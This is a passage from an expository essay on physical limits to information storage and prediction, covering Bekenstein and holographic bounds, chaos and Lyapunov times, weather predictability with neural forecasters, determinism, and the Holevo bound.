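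The distinction between being supplied with a description and obtaining one by inspection matches the two meanings of "a full description does not fit". A supplied description has to be correct only for the system's actual state. A system that relies on inspection must end up with different records for different states, which Breuer's theorem rules out for an observer inside the system it inspects. For the same reason, such an observer cannot fully check a supplied description.

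The description also needs a source. A cell gets its DNA from a parent cell, which is outside it but still inside the world. There is nothing outside the world to supply a description of the whole world, so a part that has one must have started with it, guessed it, or worked it out from inside.

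## How much information physics lets a region hold

A part has to store its description, whatever the source, and the counting argument assumes that its storage is finite. If information density had no limit, even a pebble could contain the dial of unlimited precision that records everything else. Borsten and Kim (2026) point out in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that classical physics without gravity allows this, because a computer that runs out of memory can always build denser memory in the same space. The known limits come from combining gravity with quantum theory, and physicists found them by studying black holes.

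### Bekenstein's bound

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit that depends only on an object's size and energy. If the object fits inside a sphere of radius $R$ and has total energy $E$, including the energy equivalent of its mass, its capacity in bits is

$$I \leq \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. The factor $\ln 2$ converts entropy, which physicists define with natural logarithms, into bits.

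The reasoning starts from a puzzle about black holes, regions from which nothing can escape. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy never decreases, but anyone who dropped a cup of tea into a black hole seemed to remove its entropy from the world. Stephen Hawking had found that the area of a black hole's boundary, its event horizon, never shrinks. Bekenstein suggested that this area measures the hole's own entropy, so that the second law covers the sum of the entropy inside and outside. Freiberger (2014), in *The limits of information*, explains how the bound follows:

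1. A black hole's entropy is $A/4L_P^2$, where $A$ is the area of its horizon and $L_P$ is the Planck length, about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ m.
2. Somebody lowers a package of mass $m$, radius $r$ and entropy $S$ into the hole, as gently as possible. The horizon still grows by at least $8\pi Gmr/c^2$, where $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant.
3. The hole therefore gains at least $2\pi Gmr/(c^2L_P^2)$ of entropy, while the outside loses $S$.
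4. If $S$ were larger than that gain, total entropy would fall. So $S$ cannot be larger.

Because $L_P^2 = G\hbar/c^3$, the gravitational constant cancels, leaving $2\pi mrc/\hbar$, which is Bekenstein's formula with $E = mc^2$. The limit applies even to packages that never go near a black hole, because somebody could in principle drop them into one.

The limit is about $2.6 \times 10^{43}$ bits times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. A human brain of 1.4 kg fits inside a sphere of about 7 cm radius, so it can hold at most $2.5 \times 10^{42}$ bits. A pebble of 10 grams and 1 cm radius can hold at most $2.6 \times 10^{39}$ bits. A complete physical description of the brain or the pebble would also need no more bits than this.

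### A limit set by surface area

Bekenstein's bound still allows any capacity in a region of fixed size if there is no limit on the energy inside it. Gravity supplies that limit, because a region with too much energy collapses into a black hole. De Haro, Cinti and Corbeel (2026), in *Holography as an Information Principle in Quantum Gravity*, retell the argument by which Gerard 't Hooft reached this conclusion in 1993. He considered a hot gas in a sphere of fixed size. As the temperature $T$ rises, the gas's entropy grows as $T^3$ but its energy grows as $T^4$, so the gas collapses before its entropy can become very large. At the point of collapse, its entropy is roughly the surface area to the power 3/4, in Planck units. A black hole of the same size has an entropy of a quarter of the area. The black hole is therefore the fullest store that fits in the sphere, and the limit for the region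 is

$$I \leq \frac{A}{4L_P^2\ln 2}$$

A sphere of 1 m radius has a surface area of 12.6 m², so it can hold at most about $1.7 \times 10^{70}$ bits. 't Hooft's gas would hold only about $10^{53}$ bits. If the sphere were filled with water, Bekenstein's bound would allow about $10^{47}$ bits. Bekenstein's bound equals the surface-area limit when the sphere contains about 113 times the mass of the Earth, which is enough to make it a black hole.

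Physicists call this the *holographic* bound because a hologram stores a three-dimensional image on a surface. Since the bound depends on area, the limits for the parts of a region can add up to more than the limit for the whole. Suppose a cube consists of 1,000 smaller cubes, each a tenth as wide. Each small cube has a hundredth of the large cube's surface area, so their limits add up to ten times the large cube's limit. Any one small cube could reach its limit, but they could not all do so at once, because the large cube would collapse first. Adding the capacity of the part to that of the rest, as in the counting argument, assumes that the two vary independently. Near these limits they do not, so the sum of their limits would overstate the number of possible worlds. The whole still has a higher limit than the part if its boundary is larger.

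### Bousso's covariant version

The holographic bound fails for some regions if we apply it to everything inside a surface at one moment. In a universe filled evenly with matter, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the entropy inside by eight but the surface area by only four, so the entropy in a large enough sphere exceeds the bound. Matter collapsing inside a black hole can exceed it too. Raphael Bousso's *The holographic principle* (2002) reviews these counterexamples and replaces the region inside the surface with one that light rays trace out.

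If every point of a closed surface emits a flash of light at right angles to the surface, then in ordinary space the inward light forms a shrinking shell and the outward light forms a growing one. Tracing light backwards gives the rays that would have arrived at the surface at that moment. Bousso keeps only the sets of rays whose shell is not growing, and follows each set until its rays cross and begin to spread. The path of such a shell through space and time is a *light-sheet*. He conjectures that the entropy of all the matter on a light-sheet is at most a quarter of the area of the surface it started from.

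For an ordinary object, the inward flash passes through everything inside the surface, so the limit is the same as before. For a huge sphere in an expanding universe, even the inward flash grows, and only the shells traced backwards in time shrink. The one heading for the centre reaches the beginning of the universe before it reaches the centre, so it meets only the matter in an outer layer. The counterexample therefore does not refute the conjecture.

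Bousso's *The Holographic Principle for General Backgrounds* (1999) argues that the bound must limit more than entropy, because entropy grows towards the future while the bound is the same in both directions of time. Bousso therefore read it as a limit on the number of independent ways the matter can vary. The counting argument requires this reading, because capacity depends on the states a system could be in.

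It is less clear why the conjecture should hold. Energy bends light rays towards each other, so a light-sheet that meets a lot of matter ends sooner. *Flat space physics from holography* concedes that there is no quantitative explanation of why this effect should always be enough to make the conjecture hold. Low, in *Light Sheets and the Covariant Entropy Conjecture*, argues that it is not always enough. He thinks the definition of a light-sheet is too generous and proposes a weaker bound.

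### How secure the limits are

In *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (2005), Bekenstein maintains that nobody disputes his bound for complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak. But its derivation has needed repair. William Unruh and Robert Wald objected that radiation near the horizon would buoy up the package, so it would add more energy to the hole than Bekenstein had assumed. The horizon would then grow enough to preserve the second law even without the bound. Bekenstein replied that the argument still works if the bound has a larger numerical factor, and that treating the radiation as waves restores the original factor.

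Other physicists looked for objects that break the bound. Don Page imagined a sphere divided into $n$ concentric shells by perfectly conducting walls, with a single photon in one of them. Each shell has three low-energy states, so the photon has $3n$ possible states and an entropy of $\ln 3n$, while its average energy stays about the same however many shells there are. With about 100,000 shells, the entropy exceeds the limit for the photon's energy. Bekenstein answered that Page had left out the walls. They conduct only because they contain charged particles, and the mass of those particles raises the limit to more than $2n^4$, or over $10^{20}$ for Page's sphere. He gave similar answers to examples with coiled cables and very cold gases. These answers work for a complete object, but they also show that the formula cannot be applied to the photon alone, or to any other component without the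 structure that holds it in place.

Proofs exist for restricted cases. Bekenstein and Marcelo Schiffer proved the bound for one simple kind of field in a cavity of any shape, but nobody formally extended the proof to light. In *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008), Horacio Casini derived a version from quantum field theory by measuring both entropy and energy relative to empty space. Éanna Flanagan, Donald Marolf and Wald proved versions of Bousso's bound that treat matter classically. No proof covers all matter and gravity together, because physicists have no settled quantum theory of gravity.

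The number of kinds of particle poses a harder problem for Bekenstein's bound. If there were many copies of the electromagnetic field, a fixed amount of energy could be shared among them in more ways, so the entropy of a box would grow with the number of copies. About a billion copies would be enough to break the bound, if one ignores the energy that the extra fields and the walls contribute. Bekenstein expects that energy to save the bound. Bousso's *Bound states and the Bekenstein bound* considers the possibility that some of the contributions cancel, and suggests that the forces confining the particles would add enough energy instead. A world with so many kinds of particle may also be impossible, because its empty space would collapse into black holes.

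Borsten and Kim examine this loophole and another that resembles the dial. Some theories contain fields whose value one could in principle set to any number using little energy, so a computer might store a long message in the exact value of one field. They rule this out using a conjecture that such theories break down if the value changes too much, and a proposed limit on how precisely anyone can read it. Under that limit, the number of readable digits can grow only in proportion to the computer's size times its energy. They also use a conjecture to rule out the many-species scheme, but that conjecture was partly motivated by the wish to protect entropy bounds. They obtain the limit on precision by assuming Bekenstein's bound, with a rough gravitational argument in support. These results therefore show what must be true if the bounds hold, but give little independent reason to believe that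 they do.

De Haro and colleagues describe the same practice more approvingly. In their account, physicists treat limits on information as a guiding principle and reject theories that allow too many states in a region. The practice makes sense only if a black hole's entropy counts physically possible states. If it measured only someone's ignorance, it would limit what we can know about a region but not what the region can contain.

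*Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) questions the step from entropy to information. There are several kinds of entropy, and it is often unclear which one the bound limits. Entropy calculations also group states together, which discards the endless digits of an exact position before the counting starts. This is a fair objection to using the bound to prove that those digits do not exist, but it does not help a part of the world hold a full description of the whole. If the digits exist, a full description would have to include them, and digits that nobody can read add nothing to the part's usable storage.

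The counting argument does not depend on the exact formula. If the true limit were a billion times higher, a brain could hold about $10^{51}$ bits instead of $10^{42}$, and it would still have a finite number of states.

### What a kilogram could store

The bounds are ceilings, and known ways of storing information stay far below them. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), estimated what one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could do if its designers had complete control over it. For speed, he used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A quantum system with average energy $E$ needs at least a time

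$$\Delta t = \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second. For one kilogram, this is $5.4 \times 10^{50}$. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly.

To find the limit on memory, Lloyd calculated the maximum entropy of a kilogram's worth of energy in a litre. This is roughly the entropy of radiation at more than 500 million degrees, or about $10^{31}$ bits. Bekenstein's bound would allow about $10^{42}$ bits. Lloyd stresses that this entropy only measures how much memory is available. While the computer is working, its actual state is completely determined and has no entropy.

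Compressing Lloyd's one-kilogram computer into a black hole would make it far smaller than a proton and reduce its memory to about $4 \times 10^{16}$ bits, or five million gigabytes. A black hole therefore holds little information for its mass, even though it holds the most possible for its size. Uncompressed, the computer could rewrite its whole memory more than $10^{19}$ times a second, so a reasoner at these limits would run out of room for a description of the world long before it ran out of time to write one.

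Real devices store far less than this. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* (2007) gives the capacity of a typical hard disk at the time as $10^{12}$ bits. Even a disk a thousand times larger would fall short of Lloyd's figure by a factor of $10^{16}$. Lloyd attributes the gap in performance to ordinary computers using billions of electrons to store one bit and having almost all their energy locked up in the mass of their particles, where it does no computing.

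In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied the same reasoning to the observable universe. He concluded that it can have performed at most $10^{120}$ operations since it began, on $10^{90}$ bits. If gravitational degrees of freedom also store information, the number of bits rises to about $10^{120}$. By comparison, all human-built computers had performed about $10^{30}$ operations by 2007.

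| Store | What sets the figure | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hard disk in 2007 | Actual capacity | $10^{12}$ |
| Black hole of 1 kg | Horizon area | $4 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 1 kg of energy in one litre | Lloyd's estimate | $10^{31}$ |
| Human brain | Bekenstein's bound | $2.5 \times 10^{42}$ |
| Black hole of 1 m radius | Horizon area | $1.7 \times 10^{70}$ |
| Observable universe without gravity | Lloyd's estimate | $10^{90}$ |

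### A black hole that matches the universe

Black holes complicate the comparison between part and whole, even though these figures suggest that any part is far smaller. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, added up the entropy of everything in the observable universe. In units of Boltzmann's constant, $k$, the light left over from the early universe has an entropy of $5.4 \times 10^{89}$ and the neutrinos from the same period have $5.2 \times 10^{89}$, which together make about $1.5 \times 10^{90}$ bits, in line with Lloyd's figure. A black hole of about three million solar masses has as much entropy as the light and neutrinos combined, and the one at the centre of our galaxy is heavier.

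Most of the universe's entropy is in such holes. Egan and Lineweaver put the total at $3.1 \times 10^{104}$, almost all of it in the supermassive black holes at the centres of galaxies. To find a single black hole with this entropy, set a quarter of its horizon area, $\pi R^2/L_P^2$, equal to the total:

$$R = L_P\sqrt{\frac{3.1 \times 10^{104}}{\pi}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{17}\text{ m} \approx 17\text{ light-years}$$

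A single black hole with a mass of about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ Suns, or dozens of galaxies like ours, would have as much entropy as all the other black holes in the observable universe, which has a radius of about 47 billion light-years. This is possible because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. It would take about three billion separate holes of a billion Suns each to reach the same total, although the single hole has the mass of only 54,000 of them.

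The total entropy is uncertain, so the radius is too, and Egan and Lineweaver's margin of error puts the radius between 11 and 24 light-years. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) estimates the entropy of supermassive black holes at only $8.6 \times 10^{101}$. If that is the total for the observable universe, a black hole with the same entropy would be less than one light-year in radius. By any of these estimates, a compact part of the universe could in principle have as much information capacity as everything else has entropy.

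The fact that present entropy is much smaller than capacity does not make a full encoding possible. The entropy figure of $3.1 \times 10^{104}$ measures the information missing from a coarse description of the universe, such as the masses of the black holes and the temperature of the radiation. It leaves out states in which the coarse description would be different. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010), Egan's thesis, applies Bousso's bound to the matter that now makes up the observable universe and finds that the limit on its entropy levels off at about $10^{123}$.

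Egan and Lineweaver also calculate an entropy of $2.6 \times 10^{122}$ for the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which light emitted now will never reach us. A black hole with that capacity would have to be as large as the horizon itself, 15.7 billion light-years in radius, because the same formula gives the entropy of both, so it would no longer be a compact part of the world. Egan and Lineweaver warn that the figure may greatly overstate the entropy the horizon's contents could have, and Profumo and colleagues add that the horizon may not exist if dark energy, which drives the expansion of the universe, changes in the future.

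A reasoner might try to record only the exact state of the rest, given its present coarse description. Building the black hole would make even this task harder. Stars and gas with the required mass have an entropy of only about $10^{72}$, but after they collapse the hole's entropy is $3.1 \times 10^{104}$, which doubles the universe's total. Nobody chose the hole's exact state, so the new entropy is not a record of anything. Using the hole as a blank memory would require resetting it, and Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit adds at least one bit of entropy to the surroundings. Resetting the whole memory would therefore leave the rest with about twice as much entropy as the hole could record. Writing the record into the stars and gas before they collapse would avoid the reset, but in their ordinary form they could carry only about $10^{72}$ bits into the hole.

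No one could consult the record either, because no signal from inside the horizon reaches the outside. The black hole would slowly evaporate by emitting radiation, but this would take about $10^{108}$ years. If the radiation carries the contents out, as many physicists believe, they come out thoroughly scrambled. Copying the rest of the universe would run into the same obstacle, since nearly all of the entropy to be recorded belongs to other black holes.

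## Chaos and the number of digits a long prediction needs

The physical bounds on storage concern a description of a single moment in the finest possible detail. A prediction may require much less detail, such as the positions of the planets to the nearest kilometre. In a chaotic system, though, the detail needed about the present depends on how far ahead the prediction extends.

A system is *chaotic* if small differences between its starting states grow exponentially, even though its law is deterministic. In time $t$, an initial error $\delta$ grows to about

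$$\delta(t) = \delta e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the rate at which a small error grows. Its inverse, $1/\lambda$, is the Lyapunov time, the time the error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The formula holds only while the error is small compared with the system, because two possible positions of a planet cannot be further apart than the width of its orbit.

Suppose a quantity can take any value in a range of width $L$, and the predictor wants to know it at time $T$ to within $\Delta$. Its initial error can then be at most $\Delta e^{-\lambda T}$, so the number of bits it must store about the initial value is

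$$\log_2\frac{L}{\delta} = \log_2\frac{L}{\Delta} + \frac{\lambda T}{\ln 2}$$

The term $\log_2(L/\Delta)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the answer. Chaos adds the other term, which grows by $\lambda/\ln 2$ bits for each further unit of time. The precision of the data must improve exponentially with $T$, but the storage grows only linearly, because every extra bit halves the error.

### One binary digit per step

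The *doubling map* shows where the bits go. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t \bmod 1$$

In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole number deletes the digit that has crossed the point. So 0.101100… becomes 0.01100…, then 0.1100…. Errors double at each step, so $\lambda = \ln 2$ and each further step of prediction requires exactly one more bit of precision in the starting value. A computer that stores $x$ to 53 binary places and runs the map reaches zero within 53 steps, whatever number it started with, because each step removes one of the stored digits.

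The Freshman's law for the fish pond, $r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$, is the doubling map written in a different variable. If we write $r_t$ as $\sin^2(\pi x_t)$, then $r_{t+1} = \sin^2(2\pi x_t)$, so $x$ doubles every week. Each further week of forecast therefore requires one more bit of the starting value. Specifying one of the pond's 32 bins takes 5 bits, so predicting the bin eight weeks ahead takes about 13.

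For systems in general, the rate is the *Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy*, named after Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai. Divide the possible states into a finite number of cells, and let an observer record at each step which cell the system is in. If $H_n$ is the entropy of the record after $n$ steps, the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is

$$h = \sup_{\text{cells}}\ \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{H_n}{n}$$

where "sup" means the upper limit over all ways of choosing the cells. For the doubling map, two cells are enough, the lower half of the interval and the upper half. The record of $n$ steps is then just the first $n$ binary digits of the starting value. There are $2^n$ equally likely records, so $H_n = n$ and $h$ is one bit per step. For a frictionless pendulum $h$ is zero, because after a long record the next entry contains almost no news.

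A system with many variables can stretch errors in several directions at once, each with its own Lyapunov exponent. Yakov Pesin proved in the 1970s that, under fairly broad conditions, $h$ in bits is the sum of the positive exponents divided by $\ln 2$.

### Planets, black holes and a litre of air

Jacques Laskar discovered in 1989 that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. He averaged out the planets' motion around their orbits, which left equations for the slow deformation of the orbits themselves, and ran these over 200 million years. As Laskar explains in *Is the Solar System stable?* (2012), an error of 15 metres in the Earth's initial position grows to about 150 metres in 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years. The error grows tenfold every 10 million years, so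 each such period costs about 3.3 bits. If that rate continues, the data must be at least this good to keep the error below the Earth–Sun distance:

| Length of prediction | Largest initial error | Bits per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 15 m | 33 |
| 200 million years | 1.5 nanometres | 66 |
| 300 million years | $1.5 \times 10^{-19}$ m, far smaller than a proton | 100 |
| 460 million years | About one Planck length | 153 |

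In a system of a few bodies, chaos makes the initial state impossible to measure precisely enough for a long prediction well before it makes that state too large to store. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) computes all the Lyapunov exponents of a simplified model of the inner planets' orbits. Eight are positive, and the smallest of these is about a hundredth of the largest. Even if all eight were as large as the largest, a prediction would use up only about 2.3 bits of initial precision per million years. Over 5 billion years that is less than 12,000 bits, which would fit on a page of text. But the initial error would have to be about $10^{-434}$ of the size of the system, and nobody could measure that.

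Some systems reach the Planck length within their own lifetimes. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated 1,212 sets of three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards each other. Each simulation ran until one body escaped. The program then reversed all the velocities and ran the system back. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions, so an accurate simulation should return to its starting point. At the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half failed to do so. The share that failed, $f$, fell slowly as the numerical error $\epsilon$ shrank:

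$$\log_{10} f = 0.029\,\log_{10}\epsilon + 0.15$$

Boekholt and colleagues applied this to three black holes of a million solar masses each, about one parsec (3.3 light-years) apart. A parsec is $10^{51}$ Planck lengths, and with $\epsilon = 10^{-51}$ the formula gives about 5 per cent. In up to about 5 per cent of cases, then, predicting the outcome would require knowing the initial positions to a precision finer than the Planck length, which takes more than about 170 bits per coordinate.

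The systems in that study had no overall rotation. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, found that the share of systems they call fundamentally unpredictable rises to about 30 per cent for black holes with rotation, although the researchers had expected systems without rotation to be the most chaotic. The share rises to about half for triples as small as dust grains. These results assume that Newton's equations still describe how an error of one Planck length grows, and no one knows what physics is like at that scale. Even in the equations, not every system is unpredictable. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) compared starting positions only 1/320 of a Planck length apart and still found, among the chaotic regions, regular ones in which a tiny disturbance leaves the outcome unchanged.

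Boekholt and Portegies Zwart add that the gravity of other bodies usually disturbs a three-body system by more than a Planck length. A predictor would therefore need data about distant objects well before it needed the last few digits for the three bodies.

Storage becomes the obstacle when a system has many independent parts. A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules. Each molecule collides several billion times a second, and each collision magnifies a small error in direction by a factor of a few hundred. In a classical model, the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is therefore very roughly $10^{33}$ bits per second. At that rate, the $10^{31}$ bits that Lloyd estimated a one-kilogram computer could store would run out in about a hundredth of a second.

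### Weather and the finite horizon

In all these cases, more digits would buy more time at a constant price. Edward Lorenz described a worse situation in 1969. He considered a flow with eddies of every size, in which an error in the small eddies spreads to larger ones. An error needs about as long to spread from one size of eddy to the next as an eddy of that size needs to turn over, and small eddies turn over faster. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide takes about 0.63 times as long. If the error takes a time $\tau$ to get through the largest eddies, the total time it needs, starting from ever smaller ones, is

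$$\tau(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \dots) \approx 2.7\,\tau$$

Each time the observers halve the size of the smallest eddy they measure, they extend the forecast by less than the previous halving did. The total gain is finite, so no amount of data extends the forecast beyond $2.7\tau$. The formula with a fixed $\lambda$ doesn't apply, because smaller errors grow faster.

Strictly, this holds only if eddies can be arbitrarily small. In real air, friction smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, and errors below that scale grow at a roughly fixed but very high rate. Each extra digit would still extend the prediction in principle, but only by a second or so.

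Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the process by which temperature contrasts produce storms, a criticism he later accepted. In more realistic simulations, the limit is about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averages over many forecasts keep some skill for about 23 days.

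Vonich and Hakim argue that the true limit is later still. They used GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from past weather records. They ran a forecast from the recorded weather on a date in 2020, compared it with what happened, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. When they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and measurably better than unadjusted ones for 33. To fit more than 14 days, they had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers because longer forecasts needed finer adjustments, as one would expect if each further day requires more digits.

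Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. The claim is only that starting states exist from which a month of weather follows. The adjusted states may be closer to the real atmosphere, or they may merely compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to another neural network, Pangu-Weather. At four days the states reduced its error by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the gap, but Vonich and Hakim accept that part of the adjustment corrects for GraphCast's mistakes. They also consider whether the adjusted states are an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that a network gives a desired output. They think this unlikely, because the adjustments form physically sensible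 patterns, including a stronger circulation of air in the tropics.

They also suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, since GraphCast tracks the large scales for so long without representing the small ones. Other research gives a reason to doubt this. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacks the fast growth of very small errors that physics-based models show. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced this to training data that leave out small and fast processes. In a simple test system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the true value. It forecast the slow variables better than a network trained on everything, because it had learned the average effect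 of the fast variables without their errors. Slow error growth in such a network is therefore not evidence that errors in the atmosphere grow slowly.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As the step shortened from 24 hours to 1, the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, and small errors began to grow much as they do in physics-based models. This result is harder to interpret than the one from the test system, because the one-hour version feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, which could degrade its forecasts for other reasons, and generates small-scale variation that its training data barely contain. The evidence for a limit somewhat beyond two weeks is therefore still stronger than the evidence for a limit beyond 30 days.

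### Whether the digits exist

So far, the digits that a predictor lacks have been facts about the world that it failed to store or measure. Del Santo and Gisin (2019), in *Physics without Determinism*, question whether they are facts at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In a chaotic system, digits of the initial state that are now far too small to matter will eventually decide something visible.
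2. Classical physics is therefore deterministic only if every quantity already has all of its infinitely many digits.
3. Almost every real number has an endless series of digits with no pattern, and so contains infinitely much information.
4. A finite volume can hold only a finite amount of information, by Bekenstein's bound.
5. The later digits therefore do not exist yet, and classical physics need not be deterministic.

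Del Santo and Gisin propose replacing real numbers with *finite-information quantities*. Each binary digit has a propensity $q$, a physical tendency to turn out as 1. The leading digits are settled, so their propensities are 0 or 1. The next digits may lean towards 0 or 1, and beyond some point every digit has a propensity of exactly one half. A settled digit contains 1 bit of information, a digit with $q = 0.9$ about half a bit, and a digit with $q = 0.5$ none, so the total is finite. Under the doubling map, the unsettled digits move steadily to the left and become settled on the way. Del Santo and Gisin do not solve the problem of what settles them and when, which they compare to the measurement problem in quantum theory.

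One can reply that this argument concerns which mathematics physics should use and leaves open whether the world is deterministic. Physicists write positions as real numbers because calculus needs them, and they can do so without believing that the billionth digit is a physical fact. If the notation has more digits than a region can hold, the extra digits are surplus notation, and their absence from the region does not show that its behavior is random. Suppose a system has exactly 1,000 binary digits, and at each step the first digit moves to the end of the row instead of disappearing. This system is finite and fully deterministic, yet an observer who reads only the first few digits could not tell it from the doubling map until the digits began to repeat.

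Del Santo and Gisin do consider such numbers, since a binary fraction whose digits repeat is a rational number, and they grant that rational numbers would preserve determinism. They reject them because the diagonal of a unit square would then have no permissible length, and because the laws of motion often turn rational inputs into irrational results. But both are reasons for preferring one kind of mathematics to another. Step 4 is also weak because it brings a limit from outside classical physics into an argument about classical physics. Del Santo and Gisin themselves say the experimental results fit either a deterministic or an indeterministic reading.

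At $10^{33}$ bits per second, predicting every molecule in a litre of air for a month would take more digits than Bekenstein's bound allows the litre to contain. Whether those digits exist makes little difference to a predictor inside the world. If they do, no part of the world of comparable size and energy can store them. Otherwise, a complete description of the present is much shorter but does not determine the future.

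### What chaos leaves predictable

Predicting statistics rather than a single path often doesn't require these digits. For almost every starting value, the doubling map spends half its time in each half of the interval, so this prediction needs no digits of the starting value. Boekholt and colleagues found a similar pattern in their three-body simulations when they compared how long the triples lasted at numerical errors of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-70}$. Individual triples often had very different lifetimes in the two sets, but a statistical test could not distinguish the two distributions. They note that physicists commonly rely on this kind of agreement without a sound theoretical basis.

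Conserved quantities take even less storage to predict. The energy of an isolated system never changes, so an error in its initial value never grows. This makes $\lambda$ zero in the storage formula, and a predictor that knows the energy to 20 bits today knows it to 20 bits forever. Approximately conserved quantities can be almost as useful. According to Mogavero and colleagues, the inner planets' orbits remain statistically stable for about a thousand times their Lyapunov time. The researchers found combinations of the orbits' properties that change very slowly and seem to limit the chaos. Conservation of total energy and angular momentum doesn't explain the stability, because the giant planets have enough of both to disrupt the inner planets' orbits.

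Predictions of this kind still require the right law. Laskar simulated the solar system 1,000 times over 5 billion years, with almost identical starting positions. In about 1 per cent of the runs, the eccentricity of Mercury's orbit, which is 0 for a circle and higher for a more elongated orbit, rose above 0.6. When he left out general relativity, it reached 0.9 in more than half of the runs, and more digits in the starting positions would not have corrected that.

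## What quantum theory lets an observer learn about a state

A predictor with enough memory to store every digit it needs must still obtain those digits by measurement. Classical physics allows, in principle, arbitrarily precise measurements that disturb the system arbitrarily little. Quantum theory limits both the precision and how far the disturbance can be reduced, regardless of the size of the predictor's memory.

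### Amplitudes and bits

The smallest quantum system is a *qubit*, such as the spin of an electron, which gives one of two results, 0 or 1, whenever somebody reads it. A system's *quantum state* is the mathematical object from which physicists calculate the probability of every result of every possible measurement. For $n$ qubits, it is a list of $2^n$ complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each string $x$ of $n$ binary digits:

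$$|\psi\rangle = \sum_x \alpha_x |x\rangle, \qquad \sum_x |\alpha_x|^2 = 1$$

Here $|x\rangle$ is the state in which reading the qubits is certain to give $x$. In general, reading all the qubits gives $x$ with probability $|\alpha_x|^2$. Afterwards the qubits are in the state $|x\rangle$, so reading them again gives no new information. A state with more than one nonzero amplitude is a *superposition*.

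Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, and 300 qubits have about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Lloyd's estimate for the observable universe without gravity was $10^{90}$ bits, so an arbitrary list of amplitudes for 300 qubits would not fit in it even at one bit per amplitude. Rounding helps very little. To describe an arbitrary state closely enough that no predicted probability is wrong by more than $\epsilon$ takes about

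$$2(2^n - 1)\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

bits. For ten qubits and an error of 0.01, this is about 13,600 bits. The capacity argument assumed that a full description of a thing takes as much storage as the thing itself could provide. For most quantum states it takes far more, because ten qubits can store only ten bits.

Alexander Holevo proved this limit on storage in 1973. Suppose a sender picks a message $X$, choosing message $x$ with probability $p_x$, and prepares $n$ qubits in a corresponding state $\rho_x$. A receiver who does not know the message measures the qubits and gets a result $Y$. The *Holevo bound* limits the mutual information between the two:

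$$I(X;Y) \leq S\Big(\sum_x p_x\rho_x\Big) - \sum_x p_x S(\rho_x) \leq n$$

$S$ is the quantum version of entropy. The first term is the entropy of the qubits for someone who does not know the message, and it cannot exceed $n$ bits. The other term is the entropy that would remain if they did know it. Whatever measurement the receiver makes, $n$ qubits yield at most $n$ bits about how the sender prepared them, so 300 qubits yield at most 300 bits. A photon's polarisation can point at any angle, so a sender could encode a million digits in the angle, but a receiver who has only that photon can learn at most one bit.

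In the counting argument, a part of the world therefore gains nothing by using qubits instead of switches. If the sender chooses among $N$ equally likely messages, a receiver with $n$ qubits identifies the right one with probability at most $2^n/N$. For $2^{n+m}$ possible worlds, this bound is $2^{-m}$, the same as for switches. Qubits do give the receiver more choice about what to read. A sender can store two bits in one qubit so that the receiver can read either bit correctly about 85 per cent of the time, though reading one spoils the other. With an ordinary bit, the average is 75 per cent.

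### Why one copy is not enough

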